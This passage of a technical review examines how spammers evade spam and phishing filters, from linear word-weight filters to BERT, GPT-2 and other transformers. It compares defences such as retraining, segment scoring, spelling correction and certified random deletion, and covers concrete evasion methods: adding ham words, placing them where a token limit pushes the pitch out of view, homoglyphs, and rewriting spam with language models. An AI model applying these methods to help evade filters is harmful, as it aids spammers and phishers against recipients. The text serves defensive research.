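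Later papers retested Globerson and Roweis's method on handwritten digits with randomly deleted pixels. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) found that training for average deletions worked better than training for the worst ones. *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015) also reported lower errors than Globerson and Roweis's method, especially when more than half the features were missing. Since random deletion is an average case, these results don't show which method would do better against a spammer who picks the words.

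A more serious objection is that the opponent can only delete words, while spammers often add them. If "thesis" had a weight of −6.0 in the invented filter instead of −1.6, adding that one word would lower the spam message's score from 4.8 to −1.2, but the message's worst-case loss with K = 2 would still be zero.

The method may discourage such weights indirectly, because the opponent also deletes words from ham. Once the opponent has deleted "thesis" from a legitimate message, a heavy weight on the word no longer helps to classify that message, but it still increases the ℓ2 penalty. However, the loss does not include the damage from added words. A spammer who knows about this defence can add good words instead of removing spam words, or remove more than K words.

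### Choosing features with the attack in mind

Li and Vorobeychik's experiments showed that discarding too many features can make a filter easier to evade. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, therefore include the attack in the choice of features. (The date is that of a reposted copy; the work was in print by 2016.) For a given number of features, they look for the set that maximises

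G + λS

where G is the filter's accuracy on unaltered mail and S is the average number of word changes a spam message needs to get through, assuming the spammer makes as few as possible. The number λ sets how much S matters relative to G.

Zhang and colleagues' procedure for spam starts with no features. It tries adding each available word in turn, trains a filter with it, attacks that filter and calculates the total. It keeps the best word and repeats the process. Choosing 100 words from 500 this way means testing 45,050 sets of words. With five-fold cross-validation, that takes 225,250 rounds of training, each followed by simulated attacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra time may not matter, because the owner can select features before putting the filter into service. However, the Hotmail filters have 290,000 features, so choosing even the first would mean testing 290,000 sets.

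The criterion can weight security heavily. At each step, Zhang and colleagues divide λ by the largest S among the candidates. They used λ = 0.5 for spam, so if the candidate with the largest S requires five changes on average, one extra change counts as much as ten percentage points of accuracy. They chose λ so that the filter lost at most 1% of its detection rate on unaltered spam.

They compared the method with ordinary selection, which maximises G alone, on the TREC 2007 collection. Both methods chose features for a linear SVM from 500 words. Each of the five runs used 2,500 training messages and 2,500 test messages. The attacker could change up to 20 words and either knew the filter exactly or attacked a copy trained on 500 other messages.

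With the filters set to block 1% of ham, the two methods caught about the same share of unaltered spam, with no statistically significant differences. Under attack, the new method caught significantly more spam with 100, 200, 300 and 400 features, against both attackers, though Zhang and colleagues show the detection rates only as curves. But an attacker who had only the copy and knew which features the filter used could still evade the filter almost every time by changing 20 words.

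The same experiments cast doubt on evenness as a measure of security. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between the evenness of the weights and the number of changes needed for evasion. (Their formula for evenness differs from the one Demontis and colleagues use, but it also gives higher values to more equal weights.) They suggest that evenness fails because it doesn't take the messages into account. A filter with perfectly even weights is still easy to evade if most spam scores just above zero.

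This doesn't refute the case for even weights, though. Classifiers trained in the same way probably differ little in evenness, so the test may not have shown the effect of a larger difference, such as that between an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ filter.

A spammer who knows about the selection method would naturally look for replacements outside the chosen vocabulary. The S in the criterion counts replacing "pills" with an unmeasured word as one change, the same as deleting it, even though the replacement keeps the sales pitch intact. On malicious PDF files, where attackers can easily add keywords but not remove them, the method mainly selected features with higher values in malicious files. A spam filter could benefit in the same way from words that spammers can't give up, if its owner could identify them.

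### Does a smaller filter need larger changes?

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, dispute the claim that discarding features weakens a classifier. In embedded selection, the training procedure drops features, as an ℓ1 regulariser does by setting weights to zero. They report that a fully informed attacker had to make larger changes, relative to the number of features, when linear classifiers used fewer features, but acknowledge that dropping features can reduce accuracy.

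One of their arguments is that attackers can exploit useless features. In a small artificial example, two classes differ in one feature and have the same distribution in another. An SVM trained on 20 examples gives the useless feature some weight because of accidental patterns in the data. An attacker can exploit that weight, but changing the feature would have no effect on a classifier that ignored it. The same could happen in a spam filter with thousands of rare words and little training mail.

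But the main result depends on how Bao and colleagues measure the attack. They object that Zhang and colleagues compared the absolute number of changes between filters of different sizes, and argue for dividing it by the number of features. Suppose a spammer has to change three words to evade a filter with 30 features and ten to evade a filter with 500. The relative changes are 10% and 2%, which makes the smaller filter look five times as secure, even though the spammer can evade it by changing fewer words.

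The absolute number of changed features is the better measure of a spammer's effort and of the effect on the reader, who doesn't know how many features the filter has. The relative number could matter for a second detector that looks for unusual combinations of features. Bao and colleagues report that altered examples stood out more clearly from genuine ones when the classifier used fewer features. Their results therefore support combining a small filter with such a detector more than using a small filter alone.

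### Retraining on simulated attacks

How well RAD, Li and Vorobeychik's loop of attack and retraining, works depends on how well it searches for attacks. The search picks a feature at random, changes it if that improves the spammer's objective, and continues until further changes help very little. If the final message would still be blocked, the program keeps the original message. Because the search can stop before finding the best attack, the program can run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

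RAD guarantees that the training loss doesn't understate the loss from the modelled attacks, but the guarantee needs an allowance for additional errors if the search sometimes misses the best attack. For 1,000 spam messages and a search that fails 1% of the time, the allowance is about 19 errors, with 95% confidence. In Li and Vorobeychik's tests, the failure rate fell quickly as the search used more starting points. Neither the guarantee nor the allowance covers spam that differs from the training messages.

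The owner also can't reduce the weight of the added messages without losing the guarantee. If training starts with 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages, ten rounds could add up to 10,000 altered spam messages at full weight, and spam would outnumber ham by 11 to 1. This imbalance could make the filter block more legitimate mail.

On Enron email with 2,000 word-frequency features, RAD kept accuracy, precision and recall nearly constant no matter how easy it was for the spammer to change messages. (Precision is the share of blocked messages that are spam, and recall is the share of spam that the filter blocks.) Ordinary logistic regression and SVM filters did much worse when changes were easy. An ordinary neural network did better than either, and retraining improved it too.

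This test penalized the spammer more for changes of greater Euclidean size, so the attack was closer to dense than sparse, although Li and Vorobeychik report similar results for yes/no features. In their plotted comparison on unattacked data, RAD was never significantly worse than ordinary training, but the data were handwritten digits.

They also retrained a filter on attacks generated by a model of how people edit spam, built from the Mechanical Turk experiment by Ke and colleagues. The retrained filter caught more of the edited messages that participants had submitted. The participants' edits were much less effective than the optimised attacks, so training a filter against an optimising program may prepare it for a stronger spammer than it usually faces.

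Jorgensen and colleagues tested a single round of retraining on the TREC 2006 collection. They set each filter's threshold so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam. Adding 500 good words to half of the test spam cut the recall of logistic regression from 0.986 to 0.567. Adding ten good words to half of the training spam raised recall to about 0.75. With 30 or more words added to the training spam, good words began to count as evidence of spam.

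This worked because the training and test words came from the same list of 1,000. A spammer who learns that the filter now counts those words against a message can switch to others, and the owner then has to retrain the filter again.

### Judging a message in parts

Jorgensen and colleagues' main defence scores the segments of a message separately, so that good words in one can't outweigh the sales pitch in another. They use logistic regression to estimate the probability that each segment is ham, then multiply these probabilities to get the probability that the whole message is ham.

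In the report's first example, "winner" and "free" scored 2.2, and adding "meeting" and "attached" lowered the score to −0.1, a 48% probability of spam, so the message passed. If the same filter scores the two pairs separately, "winner" and "free" have a 90% probability of being spam, and "meeting" and "attached" have a 4% probability. The probability that the whole message is ham is then 0.10 × 0.96, or about 10%, so the filter blocks it.

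The same multiplication can harm legitimate mail. If a filter gives each half of a legitimate message a 30% probability of being spam, it gives the whole message a 51% probability. Training can adjust for this, but a filter that reacts to any suspicious part tends to raise more false alarms. Salman and colleagues saw the same drawback in their 2026 SMS defence, which blocked a message when a minority of models classified it as spam.

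Besides cutting messages in half, Jorgensen and colleagues also sorted the words into spam-like, neutral and ham-like segments by their frequency in the training mail. Added good words then go into the ham-like segment wherever the spammer puts them. Two other methods compare the message with an average spam message and an average ham message, one by projecting its features onto the averages and the other by subtracting the averages from it.

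A set of 36,674 messages was divided into 11 periods. Filters with 500 features were trained on each period and tested on the next. The table shows their recall at 90% precision before and after the attack with 500 good words.

| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Split by type of word | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Split in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Split by projection | 0.938 | 0.607 |
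| Split by subtraction | 0.974 | 0.565 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| SVM | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Only half of the test spam contained added words, so a filter that caught all the unaltered spam and none of the altered spam would have a recall of about 0.5. About 10% of the added words were among the filter's features, so adding 500 words changed about 50 features. This makes the attack much sparser in the filter's features than in the text a reader sees.

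Splitting by type of word clearly protected best against the attack, but without an attack the split filter's area under the ROC curve was 0.946, compared with 0.981 for ordinary logistic regression. The split filter did better than ordinary logistic regression once the spammer added 40 words. At 90% precision, a filter blocks one ham message for every nine spam messages, which few users would accept, so the ranking at a realistic threshold is uncertain.

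The spammer's best response depends on how the filter splits the message. Scattering the 500 words through the text instead of adding them at the end reduced recall from 0.673 to 0.506 for the filter that cuts messages in half, but made no difference to the filter that sorts words by type. A spammer would do better against the second filter by removing, replacing or misspelling the spam words, and Jorgensen and colleagues took no measures against misspelled words.

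### What remains open to the spammer

Training for deleted words prepares a filter for removals, and sorting words by type protects it against additions. A spammer who knows which defence a filter uses can make the other kind of change. Using both defences would force the spammer to change more words but wouldn't make evasion impossible. Feature selection and RAD can account for both additions and removals, but only for the replacements and costs assumed in their simulated attacks.

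Jorgensen and colleagues also simulated a spammer with full knowledge by adding every good word among the filter's features to every spam message. Recall fell to 0.057 for logistic regression and 0.743 for the filter that sorts words by type. The latter's precision also fell, to 0.772. They considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. Logistic regression caught all the altered spam when the training spam contained the same words, but a filter's owner can't count on knowing the spammer's list in advance.

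All four defences force a spammer to make more changes or harder ones, but none rules out evasion. Jorgensen and colleagues trained logistic regression on spam words alone, so that it ignored evidence of ham. Added good words then had no effect on the filter, but it never caught more than 72.3% of the spam.

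## Few-word changes against neural and language-model filters

A linear filter gives "free" the same weight wherever the word appears. A neural filter that reads words in order can treat "free" as a sign of spam in "free pills" and ignore it in "feel free to call". The effect of changing a word then depends on the rest of the message, including the spammer's other changes, so the spammer can no longer find the best attack by working down a list of word weights.

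The neural filters in most recent studies are transformers, the type of network behind BERT, GPT-2 and today's chatbots. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers. It then repeatedly updates each list using the lists for other tokens, with attention weights setting how much each token contributes. A final layer turns the result into a probability of spam.

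### Searching for a few words

Suppose a message has 31 words and each has five possible replacements. A spammer who knows a linear filter's weights can compare the 155 replacements once and take the best ones. Against a transformer, the best three changes may each do little alone, so the spammer may have to test combinations. There are 4,495 ways to choose three words and 125 ways to replace them, which makes 561,875 versions to test. With six changed words, there are about 11.5 billion. *SAFER* (2020), a paper on proving that a classifier withstands such changes, points out that the number of versions grows exponentially with the number of replaced words.

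The attacker can narrow the search with importance scores, which estimate how much each word contributes to the filter's verdict. The attacker tries replacements for the highest-scoring words first and stops when the message passes. Blanking out each of the 31 words in turn takes 31 queries, and trying five replacements for each of the top three takes 15 more. The attacker tests 46 versions instead of half a million, but may miss the best one.

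Papernot and colleagues described an early attack of this kind in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). Their attacker knows the whole network and calculates how a small change to each input feature would affect each output. The resulting saliency map shows which features would do most to move the input into the attacker's target class. The attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the features, or about 32 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit.

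Unlike a pixel, a word can't be changed slightly. A saliency map can show where to make a change but not which word to put there, so attacks on text also need a source of replacement words. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) names two early examples, a genetic algorithm by Alzantot and others (2018) and a method called PWWS by Ren and others (2019). *Breaking BERT* (2025) describes two later ones. TextFooler ranks the words and swaps in synonyms until the classifier's output changes, which cut BERT's accuracy to between a fifth and a seventh of its original level. BERT-Attack takes its replacements from a language model and changed less than 10% of the words. Both were general attacks on text classifiers, not tests on spam.

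Ranking can also miss changes that only work together, as the greedy search did with "thesis" and "supervisor". If a message contains both "pills" and "tablets", removing only one may barely lower its spam score, because the other word still identifies the product.

Ranking words before changing them can still save many queries. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) attacked several phishing classifiers, including a logistic regression model that used numerical representations of word meaning. An attack that ranked the words first averaged 76 queries per email. One that tested possible changes without ranking averaged 1,425, although tighter limits also made it harder for that attack to succeed.

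Hotoğlu and colleagues compared ways of choosing which words to change in attacks on six neural filters. Scoring each word without its context reduced accuracy more than using attention weights or blanking out words in context. This suggests that the filters relied heavily on individual words even though they could have used context. Deleting words chosen by the single-word scores lowered one network's accuracy on the Enron emails from 98.6% to 65.4%, while replacing them with synonyms lowered it only to 96.3%. Many of the chosen words had no synonym, so the synonym attack changed less of the text. The experiment altered ham as well as spam, so the lost accuracy doesn't show how much spam got through.

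### Transformers compared with word counts

Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, compared the two kinds of filter on scam text messages in English and Swahili. They tested five models. The random forest and XGBoost models combine many decision trees and use weighted word frequencies. CNN+BiLSTM is an older type of neural network that reads whole words in order. mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa are transformers trained on many languages.

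The attacks altered characters or spacing, or translated key phrases into the other language. Chiuseni and colleagues measured the relative drop in F-measure, from 0% (no damage) to 100% (the filter no longer works). The table shows the drop under the heaviest version of each attack.

| Model | Altered characters | Altered spacing | Translated phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95% | 89% | 70% |
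| XGBoost | 99% | 91% | 25% |
| CNN+BiLSTM | 49% | 72% | 27% |
| mBERT | 15% | 32% | 3% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 23% | 35% | 5% |

A filter that counts words treats a misspelled word as a new one, so the weight it learned for the correct spelling no longer applies. A transformer can still recognise some of the pieces of the misspelled word. Translation hardly affected the two transformers, because their training on many languages gives a phrase and its translation similar representations.

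Chiuseni and colleagues attacked the first three models with general changes anywhere in the message, but for the two transformers they changed only the three, six or ten tokens with the highest attention weights. They did this because general changes had reduced the transformers' F-measure by less than 3% in preliminary tests. The transformers' advantage would therefore have been larger if all five models had been tested with the same general attacks. But attention weights are only a rough guide to a token's importance, and a better search might find more damaging changes of the same size.

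The percentages also understate what a scammer gains. Under the spacing attack, mBERT's F-measure fell from 0.94 to 0.64, which means it caught only about half of the altered scams if false alarms remained rare. The test set contained about 71 scams, so the difference between the two transformers under that attack could be due to just one or two messages.

The researchers checked a sample of the altered messages and found them readable, but no recipients judged whether the messages still made sense or seemed credible.

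### Where the added words go

Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, tested the oldest attack on spam filters, adding ham words, against BERT and GPT-2. They trained both models to classify email, then added words they had found by attacking an SVM, a linear-style word filter. For the Enron emails, they added 11 words at different positions. The table shows the share of spam that the filters missed after two rounds of training.

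| Position of the added words | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| No added words | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Beginning of the email | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 32.8% | 34.5% |
| After the second sentence | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| After the third sentence | 10.2% | 13.1% |
| End of the email | 5.4% | 2.8% |

All these positions would be equivalent for a filter that adds up word weights. Tang and Li argue that the difference arises because early text affects how a model processes the rest.

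Both models read only the first 32 tokens of each email, which may be a simpler explanation. The added words were mostly unusual names and terms, which a transformer tends to split into several tokens, so they could fill most of that space and push the sales pitch past the limit. Words at the end of a longer email would have no effect because the filter would not read them. The 100% figure may reflect this limit more than a weakness of transformers, and a test on filters that read the whole email would settle the question.

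Many of the words were also particular to Enron, whose employees' mail supplied the ham, so they might do little against a filter trained on other people's mail. Tang and Li acknowledge that a spammer who starts an email with unrelated names risks losing the reader. They also put the words into grammatical sentences, which often worked better near the start of the email, but nobody tested how readers reacted.

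Filters that people use can miss a lot of spam even without an attack, so a spammer may not need to change a message to get it through. Salman and colleagues found that three text-messaging apps missed between 8% and 27% of unaltered spam. The best openly available model they tested missed 9%. Three commercial services designed for email or general text missed between 17% and 85%, and the one that missed the least also blocked 65% of legitimate messages.

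### What changing the words leaves untouched

Large email providers use learned text models. Google (2023) reported that a new text vectoriser, the component that turns text into numbers, improved the detection rate of Gmail's spam classifier by 38% and reduced its false positives by 19.4%. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* describes a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam that blocks 20% more spam than before.

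These figures come from the operator and don't measure resistance to deliberate evasion. The 38% presumably describes one text classifier within a larger system. If it means a relative rise, it can't apply to all the spam Gmail catches, because the detection rate would have had to start below 73%, and Hotoğlu and colleagues cite 99.9% for Gmail as a whole.

The rest of such a system checks things that rewording doesn't change. Tang and Li mention that Google's spam detection includes Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous websites. Email providers can also check whether a message comes from the domain it names, using the standards SPF, which lists the servers allowed to send mail for a domain, and DKIM, which adds a digital signature. Kulal and colleagues note that attackers exploit weaknesses in both, but doing so takes more than changing words.

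Salman and colleagues describe apps that filter text messages by combining the content with the sender's reputation and checks on links, and phone networks that look for large volumes of similar messages. Their own tests excluded the sender's history, but a spammer's real delivery rate would also depend on the sender's phone number and the network.

*PhishSigma++* (2026) gives an idea of how much the unchanged parts of an email can help detection. Its detector uses relations between items such as addresses and links. When legitimate text made up as much as 80% of the email body (400 words added to a 100-word phishing email), the share of phishing it caught fell by less than one percentage point. But the test did not change the headers or links, and the paper excludes attackers who forge headers or disguise links.

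### Rewriting the whole message

A language model can reword an entire advertisement while keeping the product, the price and the link. If it replaces 25 of the 31 words in the earlier example with words not already in the message, 50 yes/no word features change, because 25 words disappear and 25 new ones appear. This is a dense attack by the usual count of changed features, even though the offer is the same.

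The evidence that rewriting gets messages past filters is fairly consistent, although much of it is second-hand. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites research in which rephrasing by a language model substantially reduced detection by Gmail, SpamAssassin, the commercial filter Proofpoint, SVMs and logistic regression. Kulal and colleagues cite another study in which spam detection accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. Rewording may not explain the whole drop, since newly written spam may also advertise different products and offers from those in the test messages.

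*SoK* (2025), a systematic study of phishing written by language models, separates these effects better. It started from the same phishing messages and changed only the rewriting procedure, preserving the intent and the requested action. The detectors' results still changed significantly. Changing only the language model that wrote the messages also affected every detector, but not always in the same direction. A filter that catches one model's messages may miss another's, so testing with a single model isn't enough.

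*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) suggests one reason rewriting works. Phishing written by commercial language models scored closer to legitimate email on a numerical measure of text similarity than older phishing did, and the paper infers that it is more likely to evade detection. However, some of the older phishing came from a collection dated 2005, so part of the difference may come from two decades of changing style. Similarity to legitimate email also doesn't measure evasion, because a filter can still recognise the link or the request.

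Rewriting could also help a spammer evade systems that look for many similar messages. A program could give each recipient a different version, so that no wording appears often enough to stand out. Rewriting wouldn't hide how many messages come from the same sender.

### What could replace the count

The number of changed words was already a poor measure of a spammer's effort, and it is even less reliable when the spammer can use a language model. A complete rewrite may take less work than three well-chosen changes, because the spammer must query the filter to find those changes, while the rewrite may work on the first attempt.

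The number of changed words isn't a reliable measure of stealth either. Recipients never see the original, so three misspelled words may look more suspicious to them than 25 well-chosen replacements.

One alternative is to limit how much the message's meaning changes. A sentence encoder turns the original and altered messages into lists of numbers, and the attack must keep the two lists close together. Kulal and colleagues did this in one of their attacks, requiring a similarity of at least 0.8, where identical texts score 1. The table compares that attack with two others on their logistic regression model, which had only basic text cleaning.

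| Main limit on the attack | Words changed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One character per word, and a cap on the number of words | 5.9% | 8.0% |
| At most 30 single-character edits | 30.4% | 96.6% |
| Similarity of at least 0.8 | 58.3% | 73.1% |

The similarity limit allowed the attacker to alter more than half the words. The attack changed characters, so a person would see a message full of spelling mistakes, but the encoder still rated the meaning as close to the original. The effect on a reader is harder to judge because the experiment altered cleaned text, which averaged only 31 words per email, instead of complete emails.

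Similarity scores can also miss a small change that ruins the offer. An encoder may rate "No prescription needed" and "prescription needed" as close because they share a subject and most of their words, but only the first would interest a buyer who has no prescription.

Requiring a minimum level of fluency would exclude the misspelled messages. Researchers can measure fluency by the probability a language model assigns to the text. But a fluent message may advertise something different from the original, and a language model will rate most machine-written spam as fluent. The measure helps detect clumsy edits but does little against good rewriting.

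People can judge both meaning and credibility, but they are slow and expensive, and the two judgments require separate questions. Judges can compare the rewritten spam with the original to decide whether both mean the same thing, but they should not see the original when deciding whether the rewrite looks suspicious. A useful test would keep the link and the requested action unchanged and report both judgments alongside the detection rate.

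### Defences against small changes

Kulal and colleagues tried correcting misspelled words and separating words that had been run together before classifying the emails. They attacked logistic regression models trained with and without this step, then passed the successful attack emails through each model's full text cleaning. The model with basic cleaning caught 67 of 423, while the model that also used spelling correction and word splitting caught 406 of 431.

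The attacker targeted the classifier without accounting for the later spelling correction. A spammer who tested messages against the complete system would keep only the changes that still evaded the filter after correction. Spelling correction also can't undo the replacement of one correctly spelled word with another, so it offers no direct protection against synonyms or rewriting.

Invisible characters need a different defense. *PiMRef* (2025) checks phishing emails as they appear on screen, so invisible characters have no effect. Salman and colleagues sent such altered messages to real phones before including them in their tests, and dropped one type of change that didn't survive delivery.

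They also retrained filters on attacked messages and tested them against kinds of attack left out of the training. The added resistance carried over almost completely to similar changes, but a substantial gap remained when letters were replaced with look-alikes from other alphabets, which can change how a model tokenises a word without changing what a person sees. Results against one set of small changes may therefore be a poor guide to results against another, let alone against a complete rewrite.

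### Guarantees and their limits

A certificate proves that no attack within a stated limit can change the classification of a particular message. SAFER's certificate requires the classifier to label the message correctly however an attacker replaces up to R words with synonyms from a fixed table. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) measures the limit as an ℓ0 distance, the number of replaced words. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proved that, for some texts and networks, replacing any one word with any other word does not change the classification.

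*CERT-ED* (2024) also covers added and deleted words, which matter more for spam. It deletes words at random, classifies many of the shortened versions, and takes a vote. On four of five datasets, it did better than the earlier method RanMASK in both accuracy and the number of altered texts it could certify.

A simple calculation shows why random deletion can give a guarantee. Suppose the filter deletes each word with a probability of 90%, and a spammer adds or replaces three words. The chance that all three disappear is 0.9³, or 72.9%. In those cases, the attack has no effect on the shortened text. The attack can therefore shift the vote by at most 27.1 percentage points. If more than 77.1% of the versions of the original message count as spam, the altered message still has a majority for spam. (In practice, the filter estimates these shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high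 probability, not certainty.)

With six changes, the original message needs a vote share above 96.9%. With seven, the attack could shift the vote by more than half, so the argument gives no guarantee. This protection also limits the information available to the filter, which on average sees only about three words of a 31-word message at a time.

Deleting more words can't extend the guarantee to full rewriting. At a deletion rate of 99%, the guarantee could cover 68 changes, but a 31-word message would lose every word about 73% of the time. The vote would then be strong enough for the guarantee only if the filter classified an empty message as spam, which would make it useless for short legitimate mail. Such certificates suit sparse attacks because they depend on most of the text staying the same.

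### Defences that don't depend on the wording

For phishing, *SoK* recommends modelling a message's purpose and what the reader is asked to do, because an attacker who rewords an email to get a password still has to ask for the password. *PiMRef* extracts the sender's claimed identity and the requested action, then compares the identity with known ones. Small changes, such as misspelling a company's name, can still interfere with these steps. A model that read the name character by character matched misspelled names much better than ordinary BERT.

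*PhishSigma++* similarly relies on the relations between addresses, links and other items. These defences make changing words less useful, whether few or many, as long as the spammer has to keep the same identity, request or link. They suit phishing better than ordinary spam because a phisher has to pretend to be someone else. A spammer selling pills can use their own domain and make an offer that matches it, so an identity check finds nothing false.
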